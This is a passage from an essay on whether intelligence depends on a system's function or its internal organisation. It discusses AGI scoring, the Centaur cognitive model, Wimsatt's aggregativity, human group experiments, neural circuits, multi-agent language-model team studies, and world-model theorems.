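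Hendrycks and colleagues bring in a structural consideration when they discuss "capability contortions", in which a system uses one ability to make up for the lack of another. A model that can't store new memories may reread a huge transcript each time, and one that recalls facts unreliably may search a database. On a purely functional definition, a workaround that succeeds ought to count in full. Part of their objection is functional too, and testers can check it. They expect the rereading to take a lot of computation and to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. But they also say that searching a database is no substitute for the integrated memory that genuine learning requires. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out a related gap in the definition, which doesn't specify whether prompted performance is enough. If a system remembers your preferences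 only when you tell it to consult its notes, two careful testers could give it different marks.

### Human-like structure and the Centaur model

A system could have every ability on such a list and still work nothing like a person. This is the main criticism Da Pelo and colleagues make of Centaur, the language model trained on people's decisions in psychological experiments. They distinguish functional models, which reproduce a natural system's output by any means, from structural models, whose architecture and processes must correspond to the system's own. They cite Rosenblueth and Wiener's joke that the best material model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one. A completely structural model would be a replica, so the difference between the two kinds is one of degree.

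Da Pelo and colleagues place a model on this scale by deriving a list of internal requirements from theories of how people do a task, then scoring the model by the weighted share it meets. They assess Centaur on a task in which a player repeatedly looks for treasure on two planets. The player chooses one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to the other one. On arrival, the player chooses one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. The chance that each alien does so changes slowly over time.

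The task can distinguish two ways of learning, both of which people use to some extent. Suppose the rocket that usually goes to the blue planet makes a rare trip to the red one, and the player finds treasure there. A player who simply repeats rewarded choices will take the same rocket again, while one who considers where the rockets usually go will switch to the other, which is more likely to go to the red planet.

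| Requirement taken from theories of human learning | Weight | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts its estimates after every reward | 1/3 | 0 |
| Values a rocket by combining where it may go with what is there | 1/3 | 0 |
| Keeps information between the choice and the reward | 1/6 | 1 |
| Can hold only a few items in memory | 1/6 | 0 |

Centaur therefore scores 1/6, or 0.17, for structure and 0.96 for how well its performance matches people's. The performance score covers how well Centaur predicts human choices and whether it reproduces the human mixture of strategies, but not response times.

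Both of the larger zeros are debatable. Centaur's weights don't change during the task, but its prompt contains the history of the session, so earlier rewards can still affect later choices. It gets no credit for valuing rockets in the human way because it computes each choice in a single pass, without an explicit representation of where the rockets go. But as Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed, a network can carry out a calculation without storing it explicitly. Da Pelo and colleagues did not examine Centaur's internal states to see whether it does.

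Their comparison with other language models is also weaker than it looks. Centaur typically gave the choices people made a probability of about 60 per cent, and the best of the general models, Llama 4 Maverick, gave them about 58 per cent. (These are geometric means calculated from the published scores.) But Llama could retrieve information that no human player had, including which aliens would hand over treasure in the current round. When Da Pelo and colleagues withheld this information, Llama's figure fell to about 51 per cent and GPT-5.1's to just over 50, roughly the level of chance. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an ordinary language model can match Centaur on equal terms. The underlying argument doesn't depend on this, since different mechanisms can produce the same choices whether or not these models do.

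Evidence from inside a system can be just as superficial. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur's internal representations became more aligned with human brain activity after it was trained on the experiments. Da Pelo and colleagues asked general language models to write down predicted activity levels for 14 brain regions at each decision, and the best model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.93 with people's brain scans. They acknowledge that part of this may come from copying, since the instructions included an example of typical activity levels. Their correlations also can't be compared with Centaur's, because the methods differ too much. But the result shows that a model can achieve a high correlation with brain activity without processing anything as a brain does.

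The criticism succeeds against the claim that Centaur explains how people make these choices, because a model can match people's choices through a different mechanism. But it is very weak evidence about capability. The scoring system measures likeness to people, so a model loses as much for doing better than people as for doing worse by the same amount. Centaur also loses a sixth of its structural score for lacking the human limit of three or four items in memory, although a larger memory would normally be an advantage. Da Pelo and colleagues compare functional models to an aeroplane, from which we learn little about how birds fly. The aeroplane can still fly, though, and someone who only needs it for travel has no reason to rate it lower for being built differently from a bird.

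### Identical components with different capabilities

One objection to defining intelligence by components is that systems with identical components can have very different capabilities. Swapping two leads turned the room controller from a device that corrects errors into one that enlarges them. Fodor and Pylyshyn's two sentences about John have the same words but mean different things. A list of components is therefore not enough to determine what a system can do.

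The objection doesn't show that any particular component is unnecessary. Every version of the controller had a sensor, so comparing them can't show whether a device could regulate a room without one. LeCun can also accept the objection, because he says that certain modules are needed, not that any arrangement of them would be intelligent.

It also does not count against the view that organisation determines capability. A counterexample would be two systems that have the same components in the same arrangement, and work under the same conditions, but can do different things.

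The line between components and their arrangement is partly a matter of choice. Training a neural network usually changes only the weights and leaves the units and connections in place. If the weights count as part of the arrangement, the network has the same components before and after training but different capabilities. If the whole network, including its weights, counts as one component, then training produces a different component. Someone who defines intelligence by a list of components can answer any counterexample by adding enough detail to the list, such as "a comparator whose output leads are reversed", but the list then describes the organisation as well, and the two definitions no longer conflict.

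### Organisation at different levels

Putnam's functionalism, which identifies mental states by their causal roles, is the best-known theory that defines them by organisation. But a single system contains many patterns of cause and effect, some more detailed than others, so anyone who says that organisation matters has to say which pattern they mean.

The neuroscientist David Marr provided a widely used way of separating them. He distinguished what a system computes and why from the representations and procedure it uses, and both from the physical materials that carry out the procedure. The two-state machine and the lookup table both compute the parity of 20-bit strings, but by different procedures. An engineer could build the two-state machine from relays or transistors without changing its procedure.

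Marr's levels make the disagreement about intelligence easier to state. A functional definition refers to what the system computes or achieves. Block thinks the procedure matters as well, and Searle thinks a procedure is not enough unless whatever carries it out has the right causal powers. Marr offered the levels as a guide to explaining information processing, not as a way to define intelligence, and thought a full explanation needed all of them.

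The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) surveys the work of philosophers who study mechanisms and how their organisation explains capacities. Carl Craver, a leading figure in this field, proposed a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. An investigator changes the part to see whether the whole's behaviour changes, and then changes the whole's behaviour to see whether the part changes. Disconnecting the controller's sensor stops it regulating, and setting the controller to work against an open window changes what the sensor registers, so the sensor is part of the mechanism. The paint on the casing is not, because changing the paint doesn't affect how the controller regulates, and changing how it regulates doesn't affect the paint.

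The result of Craver's test depends on which capacity the investigator has in mind. The paint, for example, may well belong to the mechanism that protects the device from rust. Somebody must therefore identify a capacity before the test can begin, usually by observing what the system achieves. The test also may not reveal a tidy set of modules. A large network of similar nodes may have no parts between the single nodes and the whole, so a system could have a capacity without any module responsible for it.

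### When a whole is just the sum of its parts

Some properties don't depend on organisation at all. Wimsatt, in *Aggregativity*, analyses organisation by asking what a property would be like if the whole were nothing more than the sum of its parts. Such a property has to meet four conditions:

1. It stays the same when someone swaps the parts around or replaces them with others of a relevantly similar kind.
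2. Adding or removing parts changes its amount but not its general character.
3. It stays the same when someone takes the system apart and puts the parts together in another way.
4. The parts neither help nor hinder one another, so that their contributions combine by a simple rule such as addition.

The weight of the three-part controller meets all four conditions, but its ability to regulate a room's temperature meets none of them. That ability fails the first condition because the device wouldn't work if the sensor and heater swapped positions. It fails the third because reassembling the parts with the comparator's leads reversed produces runaway errors.

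The second condition is less obvious. Suppose an engineer connects more heaters of the same kind to the comparator, each responding with half the shortfall. With the window open and x starting at zero, the results are as follows:

| Number of heaters | Combined response | Shortfall x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half the shortfall | Settles at 2 |
| 2 | The whole shortfall | Settles at 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 times the shortfall | Settles at about 0.67 |
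| 4 | Twice the shortfall | Alternates between 1 and 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 times the shortfall | Swings ever more widely |

An engineer who stopped at three heaters might conclude that the shortfall is always 2 divided by the number of heaters. With four heaters the room never settles, and with five the device no longer regulates it. Wimsatt warns in later work that people easily make this kind of mistake, treating a property as a sum because it behaves like one approximately, or within the range they examined.

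The fourth condition fails because a heater makes no fixed contribution. Doubling its response halves the final shortfall if the leads are the right way round, makes the errors grow faster if they are reversed, and does nothing if the wire is cut. (The equation for x is linear in every case. The condition concerns how the parts' contributions combine.)

Wimsatt calls a property emergent when it fails to be a mere sum in this way. Emergence in this sense is compatible with explaining the whole by its parts, since the parts and the wiring together account for everything the controller does. He also allows that the four conditions may not be fully independent. In the controller, the first and third fail for much the same reason, which is that the order of the parts matters.

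The conditions also reveal an assumption in the AGI score. Adding up ten abilities treats general intelligence as a sum, so five points gained in mathematics count the same however bad the system's memory is. But Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components. If the weakest ability set the score, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both have scored zero, because neither could store new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the score for each ability alongside the total.

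### Whether a definition by effects is empty

Critics can object that functional definitions explain nothing. In a play by Molière, a candidate for a medical degree says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments, it seems just as empty to say that a system achieves its goals because it is intelligent.

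The charge is largely correct about that sentence, but saying that opium has a power to cause sleep does at least attribute the sleep to the drug rather than the late hour, and it implies that other patients would fall asleep too. Likewise, calling a system intelligent implies that its success was not luck and that it would probably do well at new tasks. This helps predict how well the system will perform, but it doesn't explain how the system does it.

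However, a definition doesn't have to explain what it defines. Pharmacologists could look for the chemistry behind opium's effect only because people had already noticed that opium made them sleepy. Craver's test likewise requires a capacity to start from, and engineers can't find out how a device regulates temperature without first knowing that it does.

A further reason to keep the definition separate from the explanation is that adopting a structural definition too early would turn the most interesting claims about how intelligence works into claims about the use of a word. Newell and Simon identified intelligence by its effects, so they could present their hypothesis that intelligent systems are symbol systems as a discovery. If they had defined intelligence as symbol processing, the hypothesis would have been true by definition, and no evidence about brains or machines could have counted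 for or against it.

This reply justifies beginning with a functional definition, but not necessarily keeping it. Doctors once identified consumption by its effects, such as coughing and wasting. After Robert Koch found the bacterium responsible in 1882, they came to define tuberculosis by the infection. Someone can now have it without any symptoms, and a patient with the same symptoms may have something else. The change was worthwhile because most cases shared one kind of cause, which doctors could use to work out how to prevent and treat them. Fever is still defined by its effects because its causes have so little in common. Newell and Simon used the germ theory of disease as a model for their own hypothesis, and they noted that many diseases turned out not to come from germs. A structural definition of intelligence would likewise be worth adopting if the systems that perform well across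 many environments turned out to share an internal organisation that other systems lack.

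## Does the same set of parts give the same capability?

An engineer can rewire the room controller without changing its parts, but keeping the parts the same is much harder when they are people, neurons or AI models. A team that changes how it works often also gains a member, information or time, and any of these could explain an improvement. The most informative studies are therefore those in which an experimenter imposed the arrangement and kept everything else as similar as possible.

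### Five people in four networks

The psychologist Harold Leavitt described an experiment of this kind in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns on Group Performance* (1951). Five people sat around a table with partitions between them and passed notes through slots, some of which Leavitt had closed. Each person had a card showing five of six symbols. Each card lacked a different symbol, so only one symbol appeared on all five cards, and everyone had to find out which.

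Leavitt compared four networks of five people. In the wheel, one person was at the hub, and the other four could write only to that person. In the circle, each person could write to two neighbours. The chain was a circle with one link missing, and the Y was a chain with a fork at one end. Twenty groups of male students, five groups to each network, did fifteen trials each.

On average, the fastest correct trial took wheel groups about 32 seconds and circle groups about 50. Circle groups also sent the most messages and made the most errors, although their members enjoyed the work more than wheel members did. The average time over all fifteen trials did not differ reliably between networks. The sample was small, with five groups per network, and the task was very simple. But the students were similar across networks, so differences in ability probably don't explain the results.

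In principle, a group in any of the four networks can solve the problem with as few as eight messages, four to bring the information to one person and four to send out the answer. A circle group can do this by ignoring one of its links, which turns the circle into a chain. The circle's members had to discover such a procedure for themselves, whereas the wheel's members had almost no choice of procedure.

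Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon tested this explanation in 1955 by giving groups time between trials to discuss how to organise themselves. Groups whose members could write to anyone worked about as fast as wheel groups if they settled on an efficient division of roles. Few circle groups found one. The network therefore affected performance largely by making a good procedure easier or harder to find.

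The best network also depends on the task. In a 1964 review, Marvin Shaw found that centralised networks were faster in 14 of 18 comparisons on simple problems like Leavitt's. On more complex problems, such as arithmetic, decentralised networks were faster in all 18 comparisons. Shaw thought this was because the person at the hub became overloaded. So even for five similar people, it makes little sense to call one arrangement the most capable without saying what the group has to do.

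### The collective intelligence factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general intelligence factor. Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and in the first study a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores.

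The average intelligence of a group's members had a correlation of only 0.15 with this factor, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation. Members' skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes had a somewhat stronger correlation of 0.26. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower (a correlation of −0.41). Many readers concluded that how a group works together matters more than how clever its members are.

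A larger analysis, *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Christoph Riedl and colleagues, 2021), supports this conclusion. It combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and again found a collective intelligence factor. It also reported that how a group collaborated predicted this factor better than the skill of individual members did.

Critics have questioned both the explanation and the factor itself. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Neither taking turns nor having more women in the group helped. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the earlier data the same year and doubted that there was a strong general factor. They pointed out that a few groups making little effort on every task could produce much of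 the correlation between tasks.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers recruited people. If all the groups in a study have members of similar ability, ability cannot explain much of the difference between the groups, however important it is. Bates and Gupta's 80 per cent and Woolley's 2 per cent are therefore not estimates of the same fixed quantity.

These studies are much weaker evidence than Leavitt's on the question of parts and arrangement. Leavitt decided who could write to whom, but nobody in the factor studies assigned some groups to share the talking equally and others to let one person dominate, so equal participation might result from a group's doing well rather than cause it. Skill at reading emotions is also a property of the members, so a group of perceptive people has different parts from a group of unperceptive ones, even if both are arranged the same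 way.

### One wiring diagram and many behaviours

Neuroscientists can hold parts fixed more strictly by studying one animal's nervous system in different chemical conditions. In *From the Connectome to Brain Function*, Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder (2013) ask how much a complete map of a nervous system's connections would reveal about its behaviour. Biologists have had such a map for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but still cannot deduce the worm's behaviour from it.

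One reason is that chemicals called neuromodulators change how readily neurons fire and how strongly they affect one another. The clearest examples come from a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach of crabs and lobsters. It produces a fast rhythm that filters food and a slower one that moves the teeth inside the stomach. Depending on which neuromodulators are present, some neurons switch from one rhythm to the other, even though the cells and their connections stay in place.

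Marder's laboratory also found the reverse, that different circuits can produce similar rhythms. In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder modelled the fast rhythm with three simulated neurons and tried about 20 million combinations of cell properties and connection strengths. More than 400,000 of these, or about 2 per cent, produced a rhythm within the range recorded from real lobsters. A given connection was many times stronger in some of these circuits than in others, and differences in other properties compensated for this.

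One set of neurons can produce several rhythms, and many differently tuned sets can produce the same one. The second result supports functional definitions, since the successful circuits had no single set of internal values in common. That support is limited, because the model had a fixed wiring plan and only 2 per cent of the combinations worked. Circuits that produce the same rhythm may also differ in capability, which includes coping with changed conditions. When researchers in Marder's laboratory later heated crab nervous systems with similar normal rhythms, the rhythms broke down in different ways.

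The first result shows that a diagram of what connects to what is not a complete description of an arrangement. A neuromodulator changes the strength of connections, and strength is part of the arrangement in any sense that matters to the animal. The result therefore doesn't show that a nervous system could gain a new ability while keeping exactly the same organisation. A diagram of Leavitt's circle is also incomplete, because it leaves out the procedure the group has settled on.

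### Sixteen clues and a public table

Copies of an AI model are identical, so matching parts should not be a problem. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, compares two ways to improve a group of language models: using a better model or changing the "institution", Han's term for the rules that determine which agent sees what, which reports the group accepts, and what the last agent receives before it answers.

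In the main experiment, sixteen cards each give a clue about which of twelve options is correct, for example that it is neither K nor E. No card is enough by itself. Each of four workers, which are calls to a model with 8 billion parameters, receives four different cards and writes out the clues as records in a standard form. Software checks every record against the card the worker saw and puts the valid ones in a shared table. A fifth call reads the table and answers.

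This system beat five calls to a 70-billion-parameter model that had the same cards but not the routing and checking. Over 50 test problems, its accuracy was 0.58 higher, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.44 to 0.72. Less complete routing did worse:

| Workers and cards | Decisive clues that reached the table | Problems where the table fixed the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 workers, 2 cards each | 36% | 0% | 0.26 |
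| 3 workers, 4 cards each | 76% | 94% | 0.96 |
| 4 workers, 4 cards each | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The last two columns show how much of the task the routing performs. Once the table rules out eleven of the twelve options, the last agent only has to name the one that remains. Accuracy was high when the table left one option and low when it left several.

The checking software arguably does even more. To compare a record with a card, it needs the card's contents in a form it can read. It could therefore fill in the table without the workers, and a short program could then cross off the options. I think this makes the result weak evidence about what the same parts can do in a new arrangement, because the successful system has a checker and a table-builder that the other system lacks, and these are probably its most capable parts for this task. The systems being compared also differ in more than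 their connections, since the first system's workers had room for six cards between them and the last system's had room for sixteen.

Han concludes that a stronger model can make better use of the evidence it receives, but cannot use clues that never come together in one place. This is a narrower claim than that small models beat large ones. It is surely right, and it applies to people too. Han cites a review of 65 studies in which groups had to combine facts that different members held. The groups spent more of their discussion on what everyone already knew than on facts held by one person, and they found the right answer far less often than groups whose members all had complete information.

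Several of Han's other experiments show the advantage shrinking or disappearing:

- **Rules that detect nothing.** In a simulation where some agents profited from false reports, penalties had no effect at all when nobody could check the reports.
- **Keeping records up to date.** A rule for replacing old observations with newer ones gave only small gains over a broken version of the same rule. For two of the three models tested, the interval included zero.
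- **Better evidence that doesn't help.** On questions that require several documents, a hand-built graph found more of the relevant passages than a standard keyword search. The effect on the accuracy of the answers was too uncertain to tell from zero. With the passages held fixed, presenting them as a graph was slightly worse than presenting them in order.
- **A model that needs no help.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from working rules, compared with broken ones, in any of three settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less than DeepSeek V3.2, which still benefited a great deal. These tests had only ten problems per condition.

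The graph result is perhaps the cleanest test of arrangement among them, because the model and evidence stayed the same and only the presentation changed. The difference was about seven percentage points, far less than the 58 in the card experiment.

### Teams of agents on six kinds of task

Han designed most of these problems to have a particular bottleneck. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested agents on six existing benchmarks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest from the GPT-5 generation. They kept the prompts and tools the same and compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a lead agent hands out the work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with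 one another. In a hybrid team, there is a lead agent, and members also send some messages directly to each other.

| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
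| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so the 81 per cent rise in financial analysis took the success rate from 35 to 63 per cent. The average change across all the benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3 per cent, because gains in some cases offset losses in others.

The transcripts help explain the extremes. Questions about a company divide naturally, so one agent can read the news while another reads official filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. A single agent can make a wall in Minecraft in three steps: look up the recipe, move the six blocks into place, and craft the wall. The team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the others used effort that the team needed elsewhere.

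Comparing teams with each other is a better test of arrangement than comparing them with a single agent, because the models and the number of workers stay roughly constant. Independent teams succeeded on 17 per cent of the Minecraft tasks and hybrid teams on 35 per cent, so changing the connections roughly doubled the success rate, though a single agent still did much better. On the web tasks, independent teams managed about 21 per cent and decentralised teams 35. Independent teams did better than centralised ones on the command-line tasks, with 35 per cent against 28. The independent teams combined their answers particularly crudely, without even a vote, so some of these differences may reflect that step rather than the lack of communication between workers.

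Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of the tasks. However, the link between single-agent success and the benefit of adding agents was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for results from the same benchmark being related. They describe another result as confirming the limit because it remained significant after this correction, but that result shows only that systems score higher on tasks where single agents score higher. The limit did correctly predict 94 per cent of the 16 cases on the two software benchmarks, which had 20 problems each. But decentralised teams did better than a single agent on the office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63 per cent of the time.

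We can expect some such limit because, when more agents start out right, discussion has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each round of discussion corrects 20 per cent of the agents with wrong answers and misleads 10 per cent of those with right answers. If half of the agents start out right, the first round corrects 10 per cent of all agents and misleads 5 per cent, so accuracy rises. If 80 per cent start out right, it corrects 4 per cent and misleads 8 per cent, so accuracy falls. The turning point is two thirds. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves the general result, assuming for simplicity that the two rates don't depend on how many others are right. The turning point depends on the two rates, so 45 per cent is unlikely to be the limit for every model and task.

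### Separating conversation from extra attempts

A team of five agents also makes at least five attempts at a problem, and several attempts usually beat one even if the agents don't communicate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies of language-model teams for this effect. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat a single answer from one model, the team had no advantage when the model could make several attempts and combine them.

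One of the audited studies offers an especially clear comparison, because its voting baseline used the first-round answers of the same agents that later debated. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, a vote among five agents 74.7 per cent, and a debate among them 71.5 per cent. Debate therefore seems to add more than four points when compared with a single answer, but it loses about three when compared with the vote.

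*PACE* also gives a theoretical reason to expect little from such conversations. If every agent has the same prompt, no agent's messages can contain evidence about the answer that the others lack. The messages can still help an agent that hasn't thought hard enough, but so can giving that agent more time. Tran and Kiela (2026) report in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that, with equal budgets of reasoning tokens, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked facts. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long prompt.

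When agents hold different evidence, conversation could add something that none of them could work out alone. For example, if three people each hold one random bit and must report the parity of all three, they need all three bits, because any two give no information about the answer. But having different evidence isn't enough. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, agents with split evidence debated and did worse than random guessing among the four options, and worse than in a version where the messages had the wrong content. Han's workers, in contrast, succeeded with split evidence because software collected and checked every clue. Letting agents talk is a much weaker change to their arrangement than ensuring that the necessary facts get where they are needed.

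Adding more parts doesn't supply that organisation either. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted problems on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents with more than two million members. The agents did much worse as a group than individual leading models, and most posts received no reply. When agents did reply to posts that asked them to combine information from several contributors, they often combined it correctly. The agents ran on various models and had no obligation to help, so the study isn't a controlled comparison. It does show that the number and ability of the agents are a poor guide to what the group can do when few of them read what the others write.

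### The work that organisation takes

Arrangements differ in the work they need as well as in their results. Sunehag's notion of grasp concerns the performance a system can reach within each limit on work. Sunehag compares four arrangements of a tiny system that receives two bits and must report their parity. Each instruction counts as one operation, as does each sending, delivery or receipt of a bit.

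- In the *pooled* arrangement, one process reads both bits, computes the parity, reports it and finishes. This takes 5 operations.
- In the *organised* arrangement, two identical components receive one bit each and have stored roles. One sends its bit to the other, which computes and reports the parity. This takes 13 operations.
- In the *flat* arrangement, the same two components have no roles, so both send their bits, compute the parity and report it. This takes 18 operations.
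- In the *isolated* arrangement, the components cannot communicate. Each sees only its own bit, and no fixed program can give the right answer for all four combinations of bits.

The last three arrangements use the same components, so comparing them separates two effects. Allowing communication makes an impossible task possible, and storing roles then saves five operations each time: one send, one delivery, one receipt, one computation and one report. A test that recorded only whether the answer was right would detect only the first effect.

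The organised pair needs eight more operations than the pooled process. Three of these move a bit from one component to the other, and five arise because two components must check their roles, choose what to do and finish. In general, if a single process with all the information can reproduce whatever a group does without taking more steps, the group cannot need less total work than the best single process. The group usually needs more because its members have to communicate.

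Besides total work, it matters that the members of a group can work at the same time, and that sometimes nobody could build the pooled process because the information is private or too much for one system to handle. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off in animals. A flock of pigeons has more eyes, memories and processing capacity than one pigeon, but one bird's brain cannot work directly on what another bird has seen. The birds can still average their preferred directions. If their errors are independent, the average of n birds' estimates has 1/n of the variance of one bird's estimate. This average is nearly a mere sum in Wimsatt's sense, and swapping one bird for another hardly changes it.

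Components also need some difference between them to take on separate roles, because two identical components in identical states will keep doing the same thing. In Sunehag's example, they can wait for a task on which their bits differ and let the one holding 0 become the sender. Setting up the roles adds three operations to that task and saves five on every later one, so there is a net saving by the next task. If the components choose roles by random proposals instead, the expected net saving is positive only after seven tasks or more.

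Organizing a group takes longer when the workers differ. Suppose that each of ten workers suits exactly one of ten roles, and the only way to find out which is to try workers in roles. Finding the right assignment takes 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 trials in the worst case. After that, each request takes a single action. If four workers leave and four others fill the same roles in an unknown order, finding the new assignment takes up to six more trials. Much like Leavitt's circle groups, a group can therefore have all the right members and still lack the capability until somebody finds the right assignment.

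Rough figures from AI agents are consistent with teamwork adding substantial overhead. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a single agent took about 7 turns per task, decentralised teams 26 and hybrid teams 44. Sunehag cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's published curves for one security benchmark. Ord estimated that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same score, and sixteen agents about twice as many again. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in application development, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total kept rising as the team grew.

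### When better parts matter more

Arrangement matters most when the members hold different pieces of the necessary information or can do parts of the work separately. In Han's card experiment and Kim and colleagues' financial tasks, a better arrangement turned frequent failure into success on most or all of the problems. Dividing the work made results much worse on tasks where each step depends on the one before. When every member had the same information, most of the benefit came from making several attempts, and conversation added little or made results worse.

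In that last case, investing in a better model is usually more promising, because nothing is missing that another agent could supply. The same is true when a stronger model can do alone what a weaker one needed the arrangement to do, as Claude apparently did in Han's tests. Many findings about AI teams can therefore go out of date as models improve. A division of labour that helps this year's model may be useless overhead for the next one, although even a better model can't use a clue it never receives. Most of the models in these studies are already out of date.

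The value of a better part depends on how the parts are arranged, as with the extra heater in the controller. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses a model of firms to show how much that value can vary. Six coders each have a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and six writers have the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills in the two fields, which is low whenever either average is low. A firm of coders has a competence of 1.8, while a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers has 5. Output also depends on size, because larger firms divide work more finely but lose more time to coordination.

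| Arrangement of the same twelve people | Total output |
|---|---|
| One firm of six coders and one of six writers | 59.5 |
| One mixed firm of twelve | 158.9 |
| Two mixed firms of six | 165.3 |

These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about real firms, but they help show how much a better part adds. If training doubles each person's stronger skill from 9 to 18, competence in the single-skill firms rises from 1.8 to about 1.9, and output grows by only 5 per cent. In the mixed firms, where others can make up for what each person lacks, the same training of the same people raises competence from 5 to 9.5 and output by 90 per cent.

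## Does competence require a particular internal structure?

The same parts can perform well or badly depending on how they are arranged, but all systems that perform well might still share some internal feature. If so, a functional definition and a structural criterion would pick out the same systems, as "animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" are supposed to pick out the same animals. People could still disagree about which one defines intelligence, but not about which systems are intelligent. Several theorems in control theory and AI seem to have this consequence, because they state that any sufficiently capable system must contain a model of its world.

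### What the good regulator theorem proves

The oldest of these theorems is best known by the title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their set-up, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible.

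Suppose the state and the response can each be 0, 1 or 2, with all three states equally likely, and the outcome is the remainder when their sum is divided by 3. A regulator that responds at random produces all three outcomes equally often. One that responds to 0 with 0, 1 with 2 and 2 with 1 always produces 0, so it regulates perfectly. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always give the same response to a given state, and they called this matching of responses to states a model.

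That is much less than the title suggests, because the response could be the same for every state, as *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out. If the outcome in the example depended only on the response, a regulator that always answered 0 would be perfect, and nobody could learn anything about the system by studying the regulator. The measure of success is also odd, because it is based on predictability, and a room that is always at 50 degrees is as predictable as one that is always at 20.

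Control engineers have a narrower result that comes closer to the slogan. When the three-part room controller faced an open window, the temperature settled two degrees short. Suppose an engineer adds a part that stores a number m, raises m by a tenth of the shortfall at each step, and supplies m as extra heat:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 1 − 0.5x(t) − m(t)

m(t+1) = m(t) + 0.1x(t)

The shortfall x climbs to 1.65 and then falls back to zero, while m settles at 1, the strength of the draught. If someone closes the window, m returns to zero. In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham formalised the need for such a part in exact linear control as the internal model principle. But one number that matches one disturbance is much less than a world model, which would also have to cover actions that the controller never takes.

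### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried to prove something closer to the slogan. Their agents act in a world with a finite number of states. Each action leads from the current state to the next with fixed probabilities, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as an approximation of all these transition probabilities, which is enough to simulate the world under any course of action.

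The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Composite goals chain these subgoals and may offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to carry out a repair in eight steps, or else find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest chain. An agent has failure rate d if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − d) times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would succeed 80 per cent of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72 per cent. This limits the agent's regret, which is its shortfall from the best possible performance.

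The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching its first move. Suppose a robot at a table tries to grasp a cup and succeeds with probability P. Its goal is either to press a red button and then succeed at most k times in ten attempts, or to press a blue button and then succeed more than k times in ten attempts. It can't fumble on purpose, because every attempt has to be the same action. If P is 0.7, the chances are as follows:

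| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The best possible robot switches from blue to red at k = 7, and an observer who sees this can estimate P as 7/10. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may press either button when k is 6 or 7, because the worse option is still at least half as good as the better one. It could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8, though more attempts narrow the range.

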